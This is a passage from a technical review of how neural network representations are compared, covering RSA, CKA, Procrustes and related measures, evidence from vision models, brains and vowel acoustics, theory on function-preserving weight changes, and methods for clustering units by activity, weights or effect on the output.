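For each measure, Wu and colleagues scored every pair of models on the activations of the second-to-last layer. They then compared the scores within families with the scores between families:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between)/2).

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the scores. A d′ of 0 means models are no more similar to their own family than to other families, and higher values mean clearer separation.

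| Measure | d′ on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

RSA and CKA score nearly the same, as expected, since their formulas are closely related. Among the measures that fit a map from one representation to the other, separation falls as the map becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. Results were broadly similar on three other image collections.

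The size of these differences depends on the statistic. Wu and colleagues also report silhouette scores, which compare a model's average distance to its own family with its average distance to another and run from −1 to 1. RSA scored 0.56, soft matching 0.30 and linear predictivity 0.14. Soft matching is close to RSA by d′ but has only about half its silhouette. This may be because soft matching is a strict measure that gives low similarities overall. Lowering every similarity by the same amount leaves d′ unchanged but reduces the silhouette. If distance is 1 minus similarity, average similarities of 0.9 within families and 0.6 between them give a silhouette of about 0.75, while 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.33.

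Wu and colleagues applied the same approach to brains, using functional MRI recordings, which track activity through blood flow, from four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. They asked whether each of ten visual regions was more similar to the same region in another person than to other regions. Again, the measures that preserve geometry or the responses of single units did better than the more flexible ones. They left SVCCA and PWCCA out of this analysis because having too few images for the number of recording sites inflated both scores.

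### Combining the measures

Because each measure emphasises different properties, Wu and colleagues also combined them all using *similarity network fusion*, a method from genomics. For each measure, the method builds a graph in which models are nodes and stronger links join more similar models. It scales the links according to how close each model's nearest neighbours are, to make measures with generally high or low scores comparable. It also makes a sparse copy of each graph with only each model's links to its five nearest neighbours.

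The method then updates the graphs repeatedly. If Sᵥ is the sparse graph for measure v and P̄ is the average of the other measures' full graphs, the new graph for v is essentially

Pᵥ = Sᵥ P̄ Sᵥᵀ.

The link between two models becomes a weighted average of the links between their neighbours under the other measures. Links grow stronger if they appear under several measures and tend to fade if they appear under only one. After the last round, the method averages the graphs into one.

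The fused graph reached a d′ of 12.42 for the vision models, about three times RSA's, and 21.45 for the brain regions, nearly five times that of the best single measure. A plain average of the measures scored much lower. But the fusion also smooths the graph by replacing links with averages over neighbours, which makes the members of a cluster more alike and reduces the spread in the denominator of d′. Wu and colleagues compared the fusion with seven single measures and the plain average, but not with a single measure smoothed in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining measures and how much from smoothing.

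### Whether families are the right answer

The clusters in the fused graph don't match the six families. Self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to convolutional networks trained with labels. Transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images clustered with the ConvNeXt and Swin models. If these clusters are real, the family labels on which the fusion scored highly are only partly right. The self-supervised clusters changed when Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, instead of ImageNet.

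A low d′ isn't necessarily a fault in a measure. Two families might organise their activations differently but make the same information available to a linear readout, in which case linear predictivity should give them a high score. Wu and colleagues leave open whether linear predictivity's weak separation of families reflects real convergence between models, limits of the method or constraints set by the task. Some of the separation that measures do find may come from how they extracted the activations, since they used pooled features for the convolutional networks and averaged over image patches for the transformers.

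The tests also rank the measures differently. When Ding and colleagues deleted components, PWCCA did best and CKA did worst, but at separating model families CKA is near the top and PWCCA is second to last. RSA is the best at separating families but was unremarkable in ReSi. Separating families is a reasonable test for someone who wants to classify models by type, but doing well on it doesn't show that a measure is better in general, or that models with similar scores compute the same thing.

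### Checking against the acoustics of vowels

A stronger test would use a right answer that doesn't come from the models. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) finds one in speech. Vowels have a well-documented two-dimensional arrangement, given by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which roughly track how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard signal processing can measure these resonances from a recording without using the models under study.

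Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings in 15 languages and averaged each model's activations over all instances of each vowel. They then compared the distances between vowels in each model with the acoustic distances between them. Sixteen of their 27 representations come from trained models or direct measurements of the sound: eight pre-trained speech and audio models, four audio compression models, three spectral descriptions and the raw resonance measurements. The other 11 are controls that should do badly: nine speech networks with random weights and two versions of an image model applied to pictures of the sound.

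RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 in nearly the same order, but they agreed less without the controls. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Measures | All 27 | Without the 11 controls | Without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The controls raise the correlation because they are easy to place. There are 351 pairs among 27 representations, and 176 of them consist of one control and one other representation. Suppose two measures both put every control below every other representation but order each group at random. They will agree on all 176 of those pairs and on about half of the rest, which is 75% overall. Their expected Spearman correlation is

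3 × 16 × 11 / (27² − 1) = 0.73,

even though they agree on nothing within either group. Khaous and Wisniewski had good reason to include the controls, which show what a low score looks like. But a correlation of 0.97 over such a mixed set says little about whether two measures will agree on which of two trained models is better.

Wu and colleagues found strong correlations among RSA, CKA and soft matching over all pairs of models. Here too, some of the agreement may come from the broad contrast between pairs within a family, which are generally more similar, and pairs across families.

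Theory also gives a reason to expect these measures to agree on large differences and disagree on small ones. Yamins and Nayebi analysed versions of RSA and CKA that first remove differences in scale and duplication. When two representations are nearly aligned, CKA's shortfall from a perfect score lies between two fixed multiples of RSA's. Both measures will therefore rank two models the same way if one model's shortfall is far larger than the other's, but they can rank them differently if the shortfalls are close.

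### Choices that a measure leaves open

After choosing a measure, researchers still have to decide how to compute it, such as which distance to use in RSA. Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether RSA and CKA scores change at different rates as the number of vowels grows. In four of five configurations, switching between cosine and Euclidean distance changed the answer. Numerical precision also affected the scores. When a network represents all vowels with vectors that point in nearly the same direction, as untrained networks tend to, the cosine distances are so small that rounding errors can determine their order. Recomputing with more digits raised one score from 0.794 to 0.891 but changed none of the paper's conclusions.

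Using CKA also requires choices, such as which kernel to use. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA gave stable results with 10,000 ImageNet images, but a version that depends mainly on close neighbours needed 30,000.

The choice of inputs had the largest effect. Khaous and Wisniewski compared a pre-trained speech model with a spectral description on random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories. The pre-trained model's average lead was about 0.055, but two random sets of five vowels gave leads that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times as much. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the average lead by only 0.005. Restricting the subsets to a realistic spread of vowels removed only about a fifth of the variation.

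The results also depend on how the categories are grouped. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average, while the six strongest gained only 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

Researchers also commonly report each model's score at its best layer. This favours deep networks because they have many layers to choose from, while a simple baseline has only one score. On synthetic images of simple shapes, a ResNet-50 scored 0.731 at its best layer, ahead of raw pixels at 0.693. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared every model at the same relative depth, the ResNet's score fell to 0.605 and raw pixels scored higher than all three trained models.

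The title of their paper nonetheless goes further than some of its results support. The choice of vowels affected the size of the gap between models more than the choice of measure did, but it affected the order of the models less, unless the sets of vowels were small. For the 16 trained and spectral representations in English, rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while rankings from RSA and Procrustes correlated at only 0.64. With five vowels, the correlation between two sets fell to 0.31. These figures come only from English, the one language in the sample with enough vowel categories for the experiment, and Khaous and Wisniewski did not test the effect of choosing different categories outside speech.

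## Whether similar representations mean similar computation

Researchers usually compare representations to find out whether two networks work in the same way. Even a perfect similarity measure couldn't settle this, because a network's output depends on both a layer's activations and how the later weights transform them.

### One function, many representations

Consider a network with one hidden layer whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged (a *linear* network). If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the network turns an input x into W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible table G and replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output is

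(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before for every input, although the hidden activations may be quite different.

Suppose the hidden layer has the representation X from the earlier four-input example, with units u₁ and u₂, and the network has two outputs, the first copying u₁ and the second copying u₂. With G = diag(3, 1), the hidden layer becomes Y, with units 3u₁ and u₂, and the first output now multiplies its unit by 1/3. The two networks compute the same function, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.78.

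CCA and linear predictivity are still 1 for this pair. But a network can also contain activity that has no effect on the output. If we add a third hidden unit to X with activations 10u₃, where u₃ is uncorrelated with the other two, and outgoing weights of zero, the network still computes the same function. However, CKA with the original layer falls to 0.01, and the original layer linearly predicts only 2% of the new layer's variance.

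Two networks can also have identical hidden representations but compute different outputs. If we keep W₁ and flip the sign of every weight in W₂, the hidden layer doesn't change, so every similarity measure that compares only hidden representations gives a perfect score. But if a positive output means "yes", the network now gives the opposite answer every time.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. Their definitions concern the information a representation preserves, so this result is consistent with the example of the sign-flipped network. A new readout could recover the right answers from that network, so it counts as functionally similar in their sense even though its own answers are all wrong.

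### What fixes the geometry in a linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network, and distinguishes four types of solution.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
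| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the first two types allow, using a task with 16 items in a hierarchy, where a pea, for example, is a vegetable and a plant. They found weights that solve the task while the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. In solutions with the minimum representation norm, the geometry of the activations followed the hierarchy, and in those with the minimum weight norm, it also reflected the statistics of the inputs.

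They then took random walks through equivalent solutions to a small regression task with four training examples and 16 hidden units. For least-squares solutions, each of the 100 steps added noise to the weights and then used gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to bring the network back to a solution. RSA scores involving these least-squares networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but networks of different minimum-norm types scored imperfectly even when they computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the types of solution being compared and was only slightly higher when the networks computed the same function.

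The four-input example shows why a minimum norm helps. For X, ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 2 + 2 = 4, while for Y it is 10 + 1/9 + 1 ≈ 11.1. No network that computes this function can have a sum below 4, and any that reaches 4 has a hidden layer that is a rotation or reflection of X. CKA, Procrustes and RSA with Euclidean distances ignore rotations and reflections.

Braun and colleagues also found that noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so for suitably scaled noise the expected loss grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖². A network that has to tolerate imprecise weights therefore does best with a minimum-norm representation, and Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect. Good performance on new data doesn't require a minimum-norm representation,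 since the best solutions by that standard still allow almost arbitrary representations. Noise in the inputs doesn't favour one either, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which stays the same under any G.

However, even under a minimum-norm constraint, which forces networks with the same function to have the same geometry, networks with the same geometry can still have different functions. Flipping the sign of W₂ changes neither norm, so the two networks with opposite answers can both be minimum-norm solutions with identical hidden layers.

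### The same freedom in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear function between the two layers rules out most choices of G. ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero, still allow several changes that leave the network's output the same. We can scale a unit up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weights between the copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero.

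Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to networks with one hidden layer affects representions only through scaling, duplication and addition. For ReLU networks, they also calculate how far RSA scores against a fixed reference can vary while the function stays the same. The range grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. When there are few test inputs relative to the number of input units, as with 100 photographs, scores at this limit can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. For P inputs, the proof needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum, which is 4,949 for 100 photographs. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again gives a single geometry,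 in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

Braun and colleagues showed a similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. In separate tests, they rescaled and enlarged networks while preserving their function exactly. It took less noise in the weights to harm these networks than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

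These results establish which representations are possible, but they don't show that ordinary training produces representations like the elephant example. How much this matters in practice depends on what trained networks learn.

### Features that take up unequal shares of variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs, with one output for each feature. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on lists that were not in the training data.

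In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). If each feature has its own direction, the earlier formulas imply that losing the easy feature would lower Procrustes similarity about ten times as much as losing the hard one, and CKA about a hundred times as much.

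RSA gave misleading results for the same reason. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on several easy features, even though the networks trained on easy features could not do the hard tasks at all.

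Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. The first is that networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second cause is that a hard feature can be computed in more ways. For example, a network can test whether exactly one of A and B is true by checking for "A or B, but not both", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". These methods produce different intermediate activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs. A regression on the hard feature's final value had therefore missed some of the activity involved in computing it.

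Whether this should be called a bias is debatable. The easy feature does affect behaviour, and the networks trained on both features resemble the easy-only networks partly because they share a computation. Lampinen and colleagues accept this but argue that the imbalance still biases researchers' conclusions. Ignoring variance and treating every dimension equally wouldn't solve the problem. Such a measure would mostly compare noise, because all but two dimensions of this layer are irrelevant to the output.

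### Similar geometry with differently organised units

Two networks may arrange their inputs in the same way but organise their units differently. RSA, CKA and Procrustes compare the arrangement of the inputs, which *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) calls the decoding side of a representation. On the encoding side, each unit is a point, and units that respond similarly to the inputs are close together.

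Bertram and colleagues deliberately changed the encoding by training small convolutional networks on handwritten digits from 20 seeds, with and without an extra penalty that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Accuracy was about 98.5% either way. The table compares each set with the ordinary networks. Its last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which matches the units of two networks to preserve the distances between units as well as possible.

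| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary training | With the clustering penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, between units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, which is less surprising given that all three measures ignore rotations. Soft matching is sensitive to rotations and would have been a natural comparison, but Bertram and colleagues did not include it among the eight measures they tested. The experiment does show that ignoring rotations can matter when training, rather than an artificial rotation, reorganises the units.

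Bertram and colleagues conclude that the two sets of networks have "fundamentally different internal architectures", but some of the functional differences were small. Accuracy on heavily blurred images fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. The overlap between the units that mattered for different digits, estimated from gradients, fell from 0.46 to 0.41 in the fully connected layer and hardly changed in the second convolutional layer. The weights of that layer changed more. Connections between units that prefer the same digit became much more common relative to other connections. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies causal circuits.

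They also found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex scored close to the maximum on these measures when compared with the full population. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the other neurons contribute.

### Identical activations, different learning

Two systems may also match now but change differently with further training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that no measure based only on representations can detect this in general, and the result covers RSA, SVCCA and CKA. It concerns the last layer of weights. For one training example, the gradient that determines how these weights change is the product of the activations a entering the layer and the error e at the output. The inner product of the gradients for two examples is therefore

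(a · a′)(e · e′).

Suppose two tasks use the same inputs and network but share no labels, and the output for each task covers only its own labels. The activations are identical, so any measure that uses only representations must give the same score as when it compares a task with itself. But the errors fall on different outputs, so e · e′ is always zero, and training on the two tasks changes separate sets of output weights. Sweeney measures the overlap between tasks with *Fisher alignment*, a cosine between their gradient statistics, which is 0 for these two tasks and 1 for a task compared with itself.

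Sweeney then tested a similar case on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Each prompt ended in "The answer is", and only the permitted answer words varied, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The model processes the prompt before it reaches the answer, so the activations at the end of the prompt were the same for every choice of words. Sweeney tried to predict which of five other answer pairs would be most useful to train on before testing a given pair. Over nine runs, a score based on activations was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. An estimate of Fisher alignment was right 66.7% of the time, and a score based only on the errors was right 72.2% of the time.

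Sweeney designed this test so that activations could not help. But with 100 ordinary text domains and 24 candidates for each, choosing by activations alone identified the best source 46.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for Fisher alignment and 4.2% for guessing. Representation-only scores can therefore still be useful when activations and errors vary together, although the theorem shows that they can fail to predict updates. The theorem assumes a shared set of outputs and doesn't cover updates to earlier layers.

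### The argument that hard tasks force alignment

Independently trained networks often have similar representations, which is puzzling if representations can vary so freely. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks may converge mainly on easy features, which then dominate the similarity scores, or that there may be limits on the representations that learning can produce.

Yamins and Nayebi argue for such limits. In their *contravariance theory*, they formalise the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They distinguish *weak alignment*, where a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's, from *strong alignment*, where individual units match one to one, apart from scaling in ReLU networks. Both apply to the weighted sums that units receive, before the nonlinear function is applied.

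Their first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. A ReLU unit's response has a bend where its weighted sum crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can neither create nor remove a bend. The networks can therefore match both before and after the nonlinear function only if their bends coincide, which means that the units themselves match. This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that their sums cross zero on the task's inputs and their outgoing weights are not all zero. If the task requires at least m such units in a layer of width d, then

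share of matching units ≥ m/d.

If a task required 300 of a layer's 1,000 units, the theorem would guarantee a match for only 30% of the layer's units. Linear units have no bends, so the theorem doesn't apply to the linear networks above.

A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*, needs weak alignment only at the final layer. Working backwards, it shows that the layer before must match unit by unit, then the one before that, and so on. It assumes that each layer is *minimal*, with no redundant units, and that the weights do not belong to an exceptional set that random weights would almost never hit. When the final layers match only approximately, with error e, the share of units at an earlier layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

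1 − e² ∏L² / ((1 − θ)² d).

Each L limits how much the error can grow in one step back, and ∏L² is the product of their squares. This version also requires that no layer squash any direction completely. For example, if L is 2 at each of five layers, d is 1,000 and θ is 0.9, the bound becomes 1 − 102e², so it guarantees nothing unless e is below about 0.1. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for real networks.

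Raw similarity scores can be unreliable even if all the theory's assumptions hold. Tripling one unit's activations leaves the units strongly aligned but can lower CKA, as it did in the linear example. The theory's results for RSA and CKA therefore cover only the corrected versions described earlier. In transformers, according to the theory, units should match inside the attention and feedforward parts of each block but not in the residual stream, the running total that these parts add to. A unit-by-unit comparison of the residual stream could therefore miss a real match.

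Nobody has established that trained networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which implies that they use their extra capacity. But the theory defines m by how many units are necessary for a given level of performance, and better performance from a wider layer doesn't show that most of its units are necessary. Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually grow with the difficulty of their tasks, so the number of possible implementations need not shrink as tasks get harder.

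Even minimal networks can have different geometries if the task is too easy. Theiss and colleagues found six networks with two ReLU units each that detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. No smaller ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this, yet the six fall into two families with almost uncorrelated geometries. They give the same answers on the task's four inputs but different outputs elsewhere, so the task allows more than one minimal solution.

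Evidence is mixed on whether harder tasks make networks more similar. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on hard features were less alike than those trained on easy ones, but nothing ensured that the networks were minimal, and RSA is sensitive to differences that the theory ignores. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, where harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds even as the weights became less similar. To estimate m directly, researchers would have to narrow a layer and retrain the network, or remove units until performance dropped. Yamins and Nayebi leave this to future work.

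## Grouping units by activity, by weights and by effect on the output

Layer similarity scores treat each layer as a whole. To find out whether a network has parts, researchers usually sort its units into groups, hoping that each group has its own function. They score the similarity of every pair of units, build a graph in which the scores set the strength of the links between units, and run a clustering algorithm that looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The groups depend heavily on which score is used, because two units can be similar in their activity, their weights or their effect on the output.

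### Scoring a pair of units

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared four scores, each averaged over a set of K inputs. Two of them measure upstream similarity. Covariance is high when two activations rise and fall together:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢₖ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼₖ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1),

where hᵢₖ is the activation of unit i on input k and h̄ᵢ is its mean. Input sensitivity is high when small changes to the same pixels move both units. If Jₖ is the table of derivatives of the hidden units (rows) with respect to the pixels (columns) at input k, then

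S = |Σₖ JₖJₖᵀ| / K.

The other two scores measure downstream similarity. Output sensitivity uses the table Gₖ, which holds the derivatives of the outputs (rows) with respect to the hidden units (columns):

S = |Σₖ GₖᵀGₖ| / K.

The last score uses the Hessian, or table of second derivatives, of the loss L, the error that training minimises:

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K.

It is high when a change in unit i alters how strongly the loss depends on unit j. All four formulas take absolute values, so two units with exactly opposite behaviour count as alike.

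Lange and colleagues also used a normalised version of each score, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), for eight in total. Normalising covariance gives the absolute correlation. Normalisation stops a few highly variable units from dominating, and it makes all four scores unaffected by any rescaling of a unit that leaves the network's function unchanged.

To form the groups, they maximised a quantity from network science called *modularity*:

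Q = Σ (e_g − a_g²), summed over the groups g.

Here e_g is the share of the layer's total similarity, excluding each unit's similarity to itself, that lies inside group g, and a_g is the share of link ends that belong to the group's units. If those ends were joined at random, the expected value of e_g would be a_g². Putting every unit in one group gives Q = 0. Nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand, but finding the best division exactly takes too long for all but small layers. Lange and colleagues therefore split the layer repeatedly with a fast approximate method and then moved single units between groups at random, keeping the best division they found.

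### Two groupings of the same four units

A small network shows how these scores can disagree. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. Hidden units h₁ and h₂ copy x₁, and h₃ and h₄ copy x₂. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₃ and y₂ = h₂ + h₄.

| Pairs of hidden units | Covariance and input sensitivity | Output sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ and h₃, h₄ | 1 | 0 |
| h₁, h₃ and h₂, h₄ | 0 | 1 |
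| h₁, h₄ and h₂, h₃ | 0 | 0 |

The upstream scores give the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and output sensitivity gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. When measured by the score that produced it, each grouping has e = ½ and a = ½ for both groups, so Q = 2(½ − ¼) = 0.5, the maximum for this network. When measured by the other score, each has e = 0 for both groups, so Q = −0.5. Both groupings describe the network correctly, but they have no pair of units in common, and their adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

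If the loss is squared error, the Hessian gives the same groups here as output sensitivity. With other losses the two can disagree, even though both measure downstream effects. Suppose the loss depended only on the difference y₁ − y₂, as it does when a classifier turns two outputs into probabilities. Raising h₁ would then have the same effect as lowering h₂, so every pair of units would have the same Hessian score in absolute value, and the scores would not separate the units into groups.

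The weights don't settle the matter. If every input, hidden unit and output is a node and every non-zero weight is a link, the graph is a ring of eight nodes:

x₁ – h₁ – y₁ – h₃ – x₂ – h₄ – y₂ – h₂ – x₁.

A common way to divide such a graph is to minimise the *normalised cut*,

½ Σ cut(g)/vol(g),

where cut(g) is the total weight of the links leaving group g and vol(g) adds up the link weights at each of its nodes. This favours divisions that break few links and leave groups of similar size. Dividing the ring into two halves of four neighbouring nodes gives ½(2/8 + 2/8) = 0.25, while a split into three and five gives 0.27. There are four ways to halve the ring.

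| Links cut | Resulting groups of hidden units |
|---|---|
| h₁–y₁ and h₄–y₂ | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| h₃–y₁ and h₂–y₂ | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₄ | {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
| x₂–h₃ and x₁–h₂ | {1, 3} and {2, 4} |

Two cuts give the activity grouping, two give the output grouping, and all four are equally good.

In practice, researchers approximate the best cut with *spectral clustering*. If W is the table of link weights and D is a diagonal table with each node's total, the algorithm finds the k solutions u of

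(D − W)u = λDu

with the smallest λ. It then uses each node's k entries in these solutions as coordinates and clusters the resulting points by distance. On the ring with k = 2, the first solution is the same for every node, and the second is not unique, because two different patterns share the same λ and so does any mixture of them. Incidental details of the computation would decide which grouping comes out.

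The same kind of rescaling can also break the tie. If we double the weights into the hidden units and halve the weights out of them, the cuts that remove the least weight go through the weaker output links and give the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Doing the reverse gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. A training penalty on squared weights would make the weights equal again here, which would restore the tie.

### Upstream and downstream groups in trained networks

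Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, which varied the strength of dropout, of an L2 penalty on the squares of the weights, or of an L1 penalty on their absolute values. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, leaving 249, and analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison. The researchers then grouped the units of each hidden layer eight times, once per score, and compared the groupings within the same layer of the same network, so any disagreement came from the choice of score.

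Groupings mostly agreed within the upstream family and within the downstream family but agreed little across the two, although the researchers had expected all eight scores to give broadly consistent results. Normalisation generally mattered little, while choices such as covariance or input sensitivity made a moderate difference. Other ways of comparing groupings gave qualitatively similar results.

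Much of the agreement among downstream scores was already present in the untrained networks, so it is weak evidence about what the networks learned. The likely reason is that the scores have similar formulas. In a ReLU network, the outputs change linearly with small changes in the hidden units, so the Hessian of the loss is GᵀMG, where M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Output sensitivity is GᵀG. The two scores differ only in how they weight the outputs, so they are related even in a network with random weights.

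The upstream scores are less closely related. For linear units, input sensitivity compares the incoming weights directly, whereas covariance also depends on how the pixels vary together. The two scores coincide when the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the pixels in handwritten digits are far from meeting these conditions. The upstream scores agreed only after training, so their agreement is better evidence that the networks had learned some structure.

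Training also narrowed the gap between the two families, but only slightly. There were exceptions to the overall pattern:

- With weak regularisation of any kind, even the upstream scores agreed little with one another. Their agreement became strong as regularisation increased.
- With the strongest L1 and L2 penalties, the downstream groupings depended more on normalisation.
- With a strong L1 penalty, upstream groupings agreed moderately with downstream ones, but only when the downstream scores were not normalised.

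High modularity is not strong evidence of separate functions either. Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but units within a group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off during training. In the four-unit example, h₁ and h₂ are exact copies and Q is as high as it can be, even though copying an input is not a very specialised function.

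Finding groups does not show that training created them either, because the method usually found two to six groups per layer in both trained and untrained networks. Lange and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the digits rather than the training. They also question whether the baseline built into Q, which comes from the theory of randomly connected graphs, is the right standard for similarity between units.

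Lange and colleagues expect the mismatch to hold more widely, but they acknowledge that classifying digits may have no modular solution. If a task has no separate parts, there is less reason to expect two methods to divide the units in the same way, so the mismatch might be less common in tasks that do have them. Training can also push activity and wiring in the same direction, as the clustering penalty did in the digit networks of Bertram and colleagues.

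### Groups from weights and groups from correlations

Output sensitivity partly reflects the network's weights. For the last hidden layer, which connects directly to the outputs, G is the table of outgoing weights, so computing the score requires no inputs. Watanabe and colleagues grouped units by their weights more directly in a series of papers from 2018, combining incoming and outgoing weights in a single score. Lange and colleagues contrast this with their own finding, since a combined score can hide the difference between two groupings that have little in common.

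Filan, Casper and colleagues applied spectral clustering to whole networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), linking units by the absolute value of the weight between them. They found that trained networks often divide into groups with strong internal connections, and that dropout makes the division clearer. A group here is a set of units that connect to one another, which in a layered network means units in neighbouring layers. Two units in the same layer have no link, so they end up together only through shared neighbours, either common sources in the layer before or common targets in the layer after. In the ring, common sources and common targets influence the grouping equally.

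Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method and compared weight-based groups with activity-based ones. For the activity-based groups, they linked every pair of units by the square of the Spearman correlation between their weighted sums, measured before the ReLU. In convolutional networks, each node was a channel (one filter's output across the whole image), and for the weight-based groups, the strength of a link was the sum of the absolute values of the connecting filter's weights. They clustered either the whole network or each layer with its neighbours, using 16 groups for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They examined each group one layer at a time.

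Two of their tests gave mostly positive results. In the ablation test, Hod and colleagues disconnected a group and recorded the drop in accuracy. In the visualisation test, they used an optimisation procedure to construct an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. A high score suggests that the units detect related features. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and recorded its percentile pᵢ, where low values indicate greater importance or coherence. They summarised a network's n groups as

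F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ.

Random groups would give about 0.98. The table shows the results of clustering whole networks, averaged over five runs for the three smaller ones.

| Network and training data | Accuracy drop: weights | Accuracy drop: activity | Visualisation: weights | Visualisation: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
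| VGG (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | not tested | not tested |

Hod and colleagues found "no clear difference" between groups based on activity and groups based on weights. This surprised them because grouping by weights alone uses no information about how the network behaves when it runs. Weight-based groups did better on accuracy in four of the five networks tested, and the visualisation scores were nearly equal in most.

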